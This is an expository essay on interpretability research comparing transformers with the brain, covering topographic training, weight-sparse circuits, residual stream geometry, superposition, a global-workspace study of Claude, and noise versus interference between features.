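| Units with positions | Outputs of attention and feedforward layers | Entries of the vectors inside an attention layer | Neurons in feedforward layers |
| Source of the map | Neighbours' activations must correlate | Only nearby entries interact | Neighbours' weights must be similar |
| Long connections removed | None | Those in the output matrix of attention | None |
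| Score, with the non-topographic control | BLiMP: 0.71 (0.76) | GLUE, 16-layer model: 75.3 (76.9) | BLiMP: equal or close to the control |

Only Topoformer removes connections because they are long, and it does so only inside attention. Its feedforward layers remain fully connected, so information can still pass between any two positions in the layout.

### Whether a map makes units more specialised

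A map can be smooth however polysemantic its neurons are. Suppose two neurons each respond to both chess notation and bread recipes, and two others each respond to both French and dates. If an engineer places each matching pair side by side, neighbours respond alike, but every neuron still responds to two unrelated things. Deb and colleagues describe methods that reorganise a finished model in roughly this way, and they point out that its representations stay the same.

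Topographic training can change what units respond to as well as where they are, but none of the three methods directly favours units that respond to a single feature. TopoLM's loss is low if neighbouring units respond to the same mixture of features, and the TopoNets loss is low if they have the same weights.

Binhuraib and colleagues report that in Topoformer, average activity was highly similar for the two categories in each of their comparisons, even where the difference between them was statistically strong. A unit could therefore be selective for sentences about animals and still be almost as active for sentences about objects. Such tests also compare only two categories at a time, so comparing verbs with nouns would not show whether a unit that clearly prefers verbs also responds to French.

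One result suggests that topography could even increase overlap between features. Deb and colleagues calculated effective dimensionality, which measures how evenly a layer's activity varies across different directions:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the activity along one of the layer's principal directions. Two uncorrelated units with a variance of 1 give λ values of 1 and 1, and an effective dimensionality of 2. If their activations correlate at 0.8, the values become 1.8 and 0.2, and the effective dimensionality falls to about 1.2. In both the vision and the language models, smoother maps were associated with lower effective dimensionality, but task performance was not significantly related to it.

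If a model represents as many features as before in fewer effective dimensions, the features' directions must be closer together, which means more superposition. But the model may also represent fewer features, or represent some with so little variance that they barely affect the measured dimensionality. To find out, researchers would need to count the features that each unit responds to in a topographic model and in its control. The evidence so far shows that topographic training puts similar units together, but gives no good reason to think that it makes single units less polysemantic.

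### Training with most weights set to zero

A limit on the number of connections has a clearer effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes language models that learned to predict Python code with very few nonzero weights. After each training step, the researchers kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the number permitted, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

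Under this rule, a concept spread across many entries of the residual stream uses more of the few connections available. Suppose a model represents "inside a quotation" across ten entries, and twenty neurons need to read it. This takes 200 connections, but would take only 20 if the concept had one entry to itself. Training should therefore favour giving the concept its own entry, which also makes that entry easier to interpret.

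To see whether this happened, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. They defined a node as a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the stream. Each node had a switch that, when off, fixed the node's activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser then looked for settings that kept the task loss low with as few nodes switched on as possible.

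At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicted code about equally well. A circuit was sufficient for its task, because the model could still do the task when the researchers fixed every other node at its average. It was also necessary, because performance dropped severely when they disabled only the circuit.

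The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first feedforward layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

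This circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The task uses only 9 of them, and the other 32 may serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes responded to one thing across the whole training distribution, while others did not. Concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than in dense models. Disabling a part that ten tasks share would harm all ten, so showing that a task needs a part doesn't show how much that part is shared.

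The sparse models also had more units for representing features. A dense matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million connections. If only one weight in 1,000 may be nonzero, a square matrix needs about 31,600 rows and columns to have as many. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. So part of the reduction in sharing may come from having more neurons, as the scarcity explanation of superposition predicts, rather than from having few connections per neuron.

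For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use.

### How far to trust the small circuits

The 16-fold figure is based on the number of connections, and a circuit in a sparse model could have fewer connections because the whole model does. Counting nodes avoids this problem, and the main finding mostly holds by that measure. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and counted the nodes needed for three tasks. In two of the tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. In the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

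Drori also found that a small circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. He invented a task in which "is" had to follow a sentence with a male name and "when" had to follow one with a female name. No model would have learned this rule from stories, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 nodes. By switching off certain nodes, the search can apparently create a behaviour that the intact model does not have.

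In another task, a sentence mentioned two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The sentences used to search for circuits always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the intact model was still right 81% of the time, so it did not rely on this shortcut. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and they failed almost completely on those sentences.

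Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the model was disabled. One node distinguished questions from statements in the reduced circuit but not in the full model. This matters for stable working because a researcher who describes a node's operation from a reduced circuit may be describing something it never does in the full model. Drori set disabled activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he thinks averages may give more faithful circuits. He attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training itself.

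In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could predict where in ordinary text a single feedforward weight mattered, without choosing a task in advance. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions.

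To score a description, they measured the prediction loss in four conditions. Let *L*₀ be the loss of the intact model and *L*₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. *L*₊ is the loss when the weight is restored only where the description holds, and *L*₋ the loss when it is restored only where the description does not hold. Then

recovery = (*L*₁ − *L*₊) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

inverse = (*L*₁ − *L*₋) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

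For example, suppose *L*₀ is 2.3400, *L*₁ is 2.3410, *L*₊ is 2.3401 and *L*₋ is 2.3408. Recovery is 0.9, so the positions that fit the description account for nearly all of the weight's benefit. The inverse is 0.2. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25, and the description fit no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes descriptions so broad that they would fit almost any weight.

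In the strictest version of the test, a description also had to pass reliably on average over ten new text samples. Gao and colleagues' sparse code model had the highest share of weights that met this standard.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
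| Pythia-70m, a dense general language model | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which matches none of the pairs of rates in its results. The gap between sparse and dense models is much better supported than the exact percentages, because it appeared whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions.

A weight with one description may have several uses, because some descriptions were lists of tokens, such as "th", "ode" and "b", and the items in a list can be unrelated. Conversely, one neuron in the sparse code model seemed to have a single use, detecting numbers, but its nine input weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. In Anderson's terms, they describe uses, and a weight whose uses are hard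 to describe briefly might still have a simple working.

### The length of connections and their number

A weight-sparse transformer has a limited number of connections, but their length doesn't matter because its neurons have no positions. If the limit reduces sharing, as the circuits suggest, it does so without a spatial layout like that of the cortex.

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg and co-workers trained spatially embedded recurrent networks, in which units at fixed points in three-dimensional space send signals to one another repeatedly. The penalty for a connection grew with both its strength and its length. As the networks learned a simple inference task, they became modular, and units with similar functions ended up near one another. Single units still responded to several task variables, a property called mixed selectivity. The length penalty appears to have brought similar units together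 without limiting each unit to a single function.

This is the best direct evidence on wiring cost, but it comes from small recurrent networks, not transformers. The penalty also weakened connections in general, so the networks had fewer strong connections as well as shorter ones. To separate the effect of connection length from that of connection number in a transformer, researchers could train two models with the same number of nonzero weights and penalise distance in only one.

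Having few connections may not be enough to reduce sharing either. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from transformers already trained to classify images, then trained them further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights split more cleanly into groups, as expected of a more modular network. Zhang then found the circuit for each of 100 kinds of object, meaning the nodes needed to recognise it, and made sure that the circuits of different models reproduced their models' decisions equally well.

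In the original model, an average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes. Removing weights with the main method enlarged circuits by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Zhang also found that 2.66% of the original model's nodes, or about 2,000, appeared in at least 90 of the 100 circuits. Relative to the size of a circuit, this shared core hardly changed when 70% of the weights were removed and was about 11% larger when 90% were removed. The circuits had about a third as many weights as before at 70% removal and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole model had fewer weights.

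Zhang's models kept far more connections than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, and they classified images instead of predicting code. They also learned their features while they had plenty of connections, and they gained no extra neurons afterwards. Any of these differences could explain why the sharing remained. Still, the comparison shows that fewer connections don't always mean less sharing. It also suggests that, to reduce sharing, a limit on connections has to apply while the model is learning what its units will represent.

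### From small models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. The TopoNets language models were also very small by current standards, with about 125 million parameters. A larger model has more room to keep features separate but probably also represents more features, so we can't infer from the amount of sharing in a small model whether sharing rises or falls with size.

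There is some evidence that sparse and dense models solve a task in similar ways. One sparse circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did so in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

They also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", learned translations between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. Both results concern what information a model represents and how it uses that information, so they do not show that the dense model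 gives each concept its own unit.

Ordinary models may also have sparser circuits than the comparison implies. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that, for tracing circuits in language models, feedforward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those found by a sparse autoencoder. If so, a task can depend on a small set of neurons even in a dense model, though those neurons may also serve other tasks.

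## The residual stream as a shared channel

The heads and neurons in one layer of a transformer affect those in later layers only through the residual stream, a vector they all share. Cortical areas instead send signals along separate bundles of axons. This difference could matter for recombination, since it changes which parts can work together. It could also matter for separate timing, since everything the layers send has to fit into the same limited space.

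### Reading and writing by direction

Let *x*ₗ be the stream at one token position when layer *l* begins. The layer adds the summed outputs of its attention heads, *a*ₗ, and the output of its feedforward neurons, *f*ₗ:

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + *a*ₗ + *f*ₗ

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so layer 2's output is still part of the sum when layer 30 reads the stream, unless a layer in between has added something that cancels it.

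*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Suppose a neuron has the output vector *v* and a neuron in a later layer has the input weights *w*. When the first neuron's activation rises by 1, the input to the second changes directly by *w*·*v*. The paper calls such products virtual weights because they act as connections between layers that may be far apart. If *v* is (2, 0, 0), the input to a neuron with weights (1, 0, 0) changes by 2, while the input to a neuron with weights (0, 1, 0) doesn't change. Training can therefore create or remove a connection by turning one vector relative to another.

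The stream has limited space for these messages. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single feedforward layer typically has four times that many neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the 25 layers that have already written to the stream contain 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and about as many neurons have yet to read it. An attention head often uses only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily avoid interfering with each other, but thousands of neurons cannot all do so.

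Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components clear space in the residual stream for others. Some neurons have output vectors that point nearly opposite to their input weights. For example, if the stream is (3, 2), a neuron with input weights (1, 0) and output vector (−1, 0) has an activation of 3 and adds (−3, 0). This leaves (0, 2), which frees the first dimension. Such a neuron might do this routinely or only in certain contexts.

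### Why a stream coordinate differs from a neuron

Reordering the neurons in a layer leaves its function unchanged, and the stream has an even larger freedom, because we can rotate it. Let *R* be a rotation matrix and *R*′ its transpose, which rotates vectors back, so that *R*′*Rx* = *x*. Suppose a component multiplies the stream by *W*ᵢₙ, computes some result *a* from the product, and adds *W*ₒᵤₜ*a* to the stream. If we rotate the stream to *Rx* and replace the component's input weights with *W*ᵢₙ*R*′, it receives

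*W*ᵢₙ*R*′*Rx* = *W*ᵢₙ*x*

This is what it received before, so it computes the same *a*. If we also replace its output weights with *RW*ₒᵤₜ, the new stream is

*Rx* + *RW*ₒᵤₜ*a* = *R*(*x* + *W*ₒᵤₜ*a*)

which is the old result, rotated. We can make the same changes in every layer, rotate the initial token vectors and counter-rotate the last step, which turns the stream into predictions. The model then makes the same predictions as before.

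Most transformers rescale the stream before a layer reads it, and the common method, layer normalisation, makes the rotational symmetry inexact. Rescaling by the vector's length alone would preserve the symmetry, but layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which changes when the vector rotates.

In the earlier example, two features had the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), so each of two units responded to both. If those units are coordinates of the stream, we can rotate the stream until each feature lies along its own coordinate and adjust the weights to match. This removes the polysemanticity without changing the model's behavior, so the polysemanticity came from our choice of coordinates. But rotation preserves the angles between directions, so if three features share two dimensions, some of them overlap however we rotate the stream, and they can't each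 have their own coordinate.

Feedforward neurons do not allow this freedom, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's input separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1) and set negative values to zero. Their activations are (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), the nonlinear function changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). For this reason, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for units that the architecture singles out in a similar way.

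Whether a biological cell fires depends on its own total input, just as a feedforward neuron's activation does. Researchers can describe the activity of many cells along new axes, as Tafazoli and colleagues did when they looked for a colour direction in the monkey cortex, but they cannot rotate the cells themselves without changing what the circuit computes. The closest counterpart of a cell with mixed selectivity is therefore a feedforward neuron. We would learn little about the transformer by counting the uses of a stream coordinate, because another model with the same behaviour could have a different count.

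### Coordinates that trained models favour

If no coordinate of the stream is special, a strong feature should usually spread over all of them. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a feature with a random direction contributes about 1/36 of its size to a typical coordinate. But Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate.

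Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced extreme values somewhere in a large sample of text. The researchers also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for values that follow a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Features with random directions should give a kurtosis of 3. The stream's kurtosis was much higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates.

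The researchers first suspected layer normalisation, so they trained a model with a version that treats all orientations alike. The extreme values remained. They also suspected rounding, since computers add large and small numbers imprecisely. When they rotated this model after training, its prediction error changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random starting weights.

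They then inserted random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream, and trained the model from scratch. When every layer used the same rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream's coordinates but reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost vanished. The favoured coordinates therefore arise when layers share coordinates during training. Both models predicted text as well as the original, so the model does not need favoured coordinates to perform well.

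That left Adam, a widely used training method, as the main suspected cause. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, the slopes that indicate how the weight should change. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves only along the first axis, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up, contrasts this with plain gradient descent, which gives the same model whether or not we rotate its parameters before training and rotate them back afterwards.

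Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not claim to have proved that the Adam optimizer makes some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. But if a training method can produce unusual coordinates that the model does not need, an unusual coordinate is not evidence of a part with its own function. There is a similar doubt about a brain region that stands out on a scan when the blood supply could be the cause.

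### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition occurs when there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own dimension. The simplest example that shows both its benefit and its drawback has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction has length 1, so the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5. To read a feature, a neuron takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero.

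If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the vector is the first direction. The three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the cutoff removes both errors. If the first and second features are both active with strength 1, each adds 1 to its own reading and subtracts 0.5 from the other's.

| Active features | Readings before the cutoff | Readings after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
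| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A more sophisticated reader could recover the true strengths of two active features by solving two equations for two unknowns, if it had the information that the third was inactive. But no reader can distinguish all three features at equal strength from none of them. As Shi and colleagues point out, the three directions add up to zero, so both cases leave the same vector.

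How often this matters depends on how rarely the features are active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active, at least one of the other two is also active about 2% of the time. If each is active 30% of the time, that figure rises to 51%.

Sharing a dimension can be worthwhile even though it sometimes causes errors. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Both readings are correct unless both features are active, when they cancel and both read as zero. If each is independently active with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*², and the total expected squared error is 2*p*². Giving the dimension to one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected squared error of *p*. With *p* at 1%, sharing has an error of 0.0002, while dropping a feature has an error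 of 0.01, which is 50 times as large. Sharing has the smaller error whenever *p* is below one half.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements. They trained a small network to store 20 features of decreasing importance in 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first by placing pairs of less important features in opposite directions. A version without the final cutoff never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not remove the errors.

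### Rare overlap as a condition for sharing

Anderson's claim about separate timing has the same structure. It relies on shared parts and on demands that rarely occur together. Many features of text, such as chess notation and bread recipes, also rarely occur together, so the claim passes Bartha's test. The toy models support it without evidence from neuroscience.

Anderson uses separate timing to explain why sharing does little harm, but in the toy models it is also part of the reason that sharing occurs. This holds for neurons as well as directions. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues applied a nonlinear function to the five hidden units of a small network, neurons shifted from representing one feature to representing several as the ten features became rarer. They warn that the nonlinear function doesn't help this network and only restricts how it can store information, so the details may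 not apply to real models.

Which features shared dimensions also depended on how often they occurred together. The networks tended to place features that often occurred together at right angles, where they did not interfere, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. If large models do the same, this could help explain why the features of a polysemantic neuron often seem unrelated, since unrelated topics rarely appear in the same text.

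Anderson gives a different reason for sharing. On his account, a circuit acquires a new use because its working suits the new task. In superposition, two features can share a neuron merely because they are rarely active at the same time, and the neuron need not do anything that suits both. Finding that a neuron is shared through superposition is therefore not evidence that it has a stable working.

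In a transformer, each token position has its own stream, so two features interfere directly only if they are active at the same position and layer. Features of different words can still mix when an attention head adds up information from several positions. The same input always produces the same interference, so the error isn't random. Anderson's animal settles a conflict by attending to the more urgent problem, whereas in the toy networks conflicts are settled in advance because the more important features get more representational space.

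Whether features are active at different times matters only if their directions overlap, because a linear readout can recover perpendicular features exactly even when they are always active together. For overlapping features, the number active together matters more than the number stored. Shi and colleagues report theoretical results for a single linear readout that must recover any permitted combination of active features. The number of dimensions that suffices grows with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number stored. At that rate, doubling the number active at once quadruples the dimensions, while doubling the number stored from one million to two million adds about 5%. A method that searches for the smallest set of features that fits the vector can work with far fewer dimensions, roughly in proportion to the number active.

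Large models may satisfy the condition that few features are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the stream in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. But training penalised the autoencoder for using many features at once, so the method favoured this result. About 65% of its features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the reconstruction may have missed as much as 35% of the variance in the model's activations. The experiment shows that a sparse description captures much of the stream, but not that the model itself uses so few features at a time.

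The geometry applies to any system that represents features as directions across its units. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats superposition as a link between long-standing questions about coding in the brain and the interpretation of artificial networks. But determining whether a given brain circuit uses superposition requires knowing how many features it represents and in which directions.

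### Nerve tracts and communication subspaces

Two brain areas can exchange signals directly only if axons connect them. To bring a distant circuit into a new task, a brain has to use an existing tract, relay the signal through other areas or grow new fibres. In a transformer, training can connect any earlier component to any later one by aligning the vectors the first writes to the residual stream with those the second reads from it.

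But brains also seem to use directions within their tracts. In 2019, João Semedo and co-workers recorded groups of neurons simultaneously in the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, of anaesthetised monkeys, and tried to predict fluctuations in V2 from those in V1. A small number of activity patterns in V1 were enough, and these were not the patterns that varied most within V1. They called this set of patterns a communication subspace.

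To see how such a subspace could work, suppose a V2 cell receives the firing rate of one V1 cell minus that of another. If both V1 cells fire 3 Hz faster, the V2 cell's input does not change, but if one fires 3 Hz faster and the other 3 Hz slower, it changes by 6 Hz. V1 can therefore have activity that V2 does not respond to, and could in principle send different signals to different areas by using different directions. The recordings were correlational, so inputs that V1 and V2 share might explain some of the relationship.

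Fixed tracts and routing by direction thus differ in degree. In the cortex, the wiring determines which areas can receive a signal, and directions may determine which part of it affects them. In a transformer, directions determine both. Training fixes these directions, so the input changes only which of them carry activity and which token positions the attention heads draw on.

This difference does not prevent recombination, because Anderson's evidence for recombination does not depend on how signals travel between regions. If anything, the stream makes recombination easier, because it connects every pair of components in different layers without needing a separate fibre for each pair. But a component may not respond to a signal it can read, so experiments are needed to determine how widely transformers share information.

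### A workspace inside the stream

Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that the processors can read from. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with the same function in Anthropic's Claude models. They studied access to information and took no position on whether a model has experiences.

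Every layer can read the whole stream, so the whole stream can't be the workspace. The researchers therefore looked for directions that the model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the stream would alter the model's tendency to produce each token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per token. At a typical position, about 25 of these directions were active above chance. They accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the stream, and they behaved like a workspace only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

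These few directions had large effects. When prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8, and the direction for "spider" was active although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step like this, replacing the step with a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

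Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether different operations read the same signal. They replaced "France" with "China" in the stream while the model completed statements about the country's capital, its language and its continent. In each case, the model gave the answer for China. They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The replacement produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in these directions.

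This is good evidence for recombination, because the researchers changed one signal and traced its effect on several different operations. But the operations shared a signal, while Anderson's claim is about shared parts. A capital-finding circuit and a language-finding circuit could both read "China" without sharing any heads or neurons.

Some processes also did not use the shared representation. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must also have represented the language in some other form, which the replacement left intact. Counting the uses of one direction can therefore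 miss other representations of the same fact.

The resemblance to the brain is partial. According to the theory, a brain's workspace broadcasts through recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas. Within a single pass, a transformer broadcasts only from earlier layers to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processors. They did find something like ignition, the abrupt shift to one interpretation that the theory predicts. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, early layers represented both countries in proportion to the blend, while layers beyond about 38% of the depth mostly represented one country or the other. It is unclear whether the brain uses the same mechanism.

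Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, discussed the findings with Anthropic's researchers before publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache explain that the report changed during these exchanges, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic, which makes the models, ran the experiments. The experiments cover only concepts that a single token can name, so they may have missed part of any workspace.

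### The same heads and features in different tasks

Testing Anderson's claims about parts requires following a component from one task to another. Attention heads are convenient for this because their work divides into two separate steps, as Elhage and colleagues explain in their 2021 framework. One step selects which token positions to read from, and the other applies a fixed matrix to the information there. Like any trained weight, the matrix is the same in every task, but this counts as a stable working only if the matrix does one describable thing, such as copying a word.

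In 2024, Jack Merullo and co-workers compared the circuits that a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 uses for two tasks. In one, the model had to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name mentioned only once. In the other, it had to give the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, and these heads played similar roles in both tasks.

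The model was right only 49.6% of the time on the task with coloured objects. Merullo and co-workers adjusted four middle-layer heads to make the circuit work as it did in the task with names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The model already had the heads needed for a better solution but did not use them in the same way on this task. This fits recombination, since much of the difference between the tasks lay in how shared heads contributed.

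It is also some of the best evidence for stable working in a transformer, because the researchers intervened on the heads instead of only recording their activity. But both tasks require the model to pick one of several words from earlier in the text and repeat it, so they are two versions of one kind of task, like the monkeys' judgements of cats and cars. A head that copies words in both might still do something quite different in arithmetic or translation.

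In 2025, Jack Lindsey and co-workers described reuse across less similar tasks. While tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, they found a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. The same feature was active in texts that never mention addition, such as a list of references in which the year of an article depends on the journal's volume number. This closely matches Anderson's example of a sorting procedure, because the same working, a small sum, has uses in both arithmetic and bibliography.

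Lindsey and co-workers found the addition feature by training a substitute for the model's feedforward layers, so the feature is not a component of the model itself. Researchers dispute how faithfully such substitutes describe the original. A single feature in the substitute may also correspond to many neurons in the model, each of which contributes to other features too. The addition feature could then have a stable working even if none of those neurons has one. Anderson assigned a brain region's working to a piece of tissue, but in a transformer, the part that keeps its working from task to task may be a direction spread across many neurons.

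## Noise in neurons and interference between features

In a brain, spreading a feature across many neurons can protect it from noise, because the random errors of separate neurons partly cancel. Neuroscientists have used noise to argue both for and against neurons responding to several things at once. A trained transformer has almost no such noise. When one of its features is hard to read, the usual cause is interference from other features active at the same time. An explanation that relies on noise may therefore fail Bartha's test for whether it carries over to transformers.

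### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A neuron rarely responds exactly the same way twice. Suppose a monkey sees one picture five times and a cell fires 8, 12, 10, 6 and 14 spikes. Neuroscientists summarise this variation with the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count over repeats divided by its mean. Here the mean is 10 and the sample variance is also 10 (the squared deviations add up to 40, divided by 4), so the Fano factor is 1. Spikes that occur independently at a constant average rate also have a Fano factor of 1.

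Neurons can vary together as well. *Modelling the neural code in large populations of correlated neurons* defines noise correlations as the correlations between neurons' responses to repeated presentations of the same stimulus. They limit what averaging can achieve. If *n* neurons each have a noise variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ

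If 100 neurons have independent noise of equal variance, the noise in their average has 0.01 times the variance of a single neuron's noise. If the noise in each pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.1, the ratio is about 0.11, and it stays above 0.1 however many neurons we add. A readout that adds some neurons and subtracts others can cancel part of the shared noise.

A transformer with fixed weights computes the same activations each time it receives the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. A chatbot can still give different answers to the same question because the software usually draws each token at random from the probabilities the model has computed. The chosen token then becomes part of the next input.

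Interference between features is as repeatable as the rest of the computation. Averaging over 100 repeats of the same input would reduce the variance of independent noise by a factor of 100 but leave interference unchanged.

The distinction between noise and interference is less clear in brains. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) argue that "noise" is often a misnomer for factors that experimenters did not or could not measure. If a cell's response depends partly on the animal's hunger, which nobody recorded, its firing seems to vary at random. Some of the brain's apparent noise may therefore be interference from unmeasured variables.

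### What spreading a feature gains

An illustrative calculation, not taken from the literature, shows when spreading helps. Suppose ten features share 100 neurons, and each neuron has independent noise with a variance of 1. In a dedicated code, each feature has ten neurons of its own, and all ten rise by 1 when the feature is active at strength 1. Averaging the ten gives the feature's strength with a noise variance of 0.10.

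In a spread code, each feature changes all 100 neurons by +1 or −1, with the signs chosen at random. To read feature A, we multiply each neuron's activation by A's sign for that neuron and average the results. The noise variance is now only 0.01. But the average also picks up a little of every other active feature, because two features' signs rarely match on exactly half the neurons. Each other feature active at strength 1 adds 0.01 to the expected squared error.

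The spread code also uses more energy. If we measure energy as the sum of the squared changes in activation, an active feature uses 10 units in the dedicated code and 100 in the spread one. To bring this down to 10, we must shrink each change to about 0.32. The reader must then scale the result up, which raises the noise variance to 0.10. The interference stays the same, because all the features shrank by the same factor.

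| | Ten neurons per feature | All 100 neurons, same strength | All 100 neurons, same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per active feature | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Squared error from noise | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Squared error from each other active feature | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total with all ten features active | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Same total without noise | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The gain in reliability came entirely from the extra energy, and the interference came from choosing the signs at random. Ten patterns can all be perpendicular to each other in 100 dimensions. If they are, the interference disappears, and the spread code does exactly as well as the dedicated one at equal energy.

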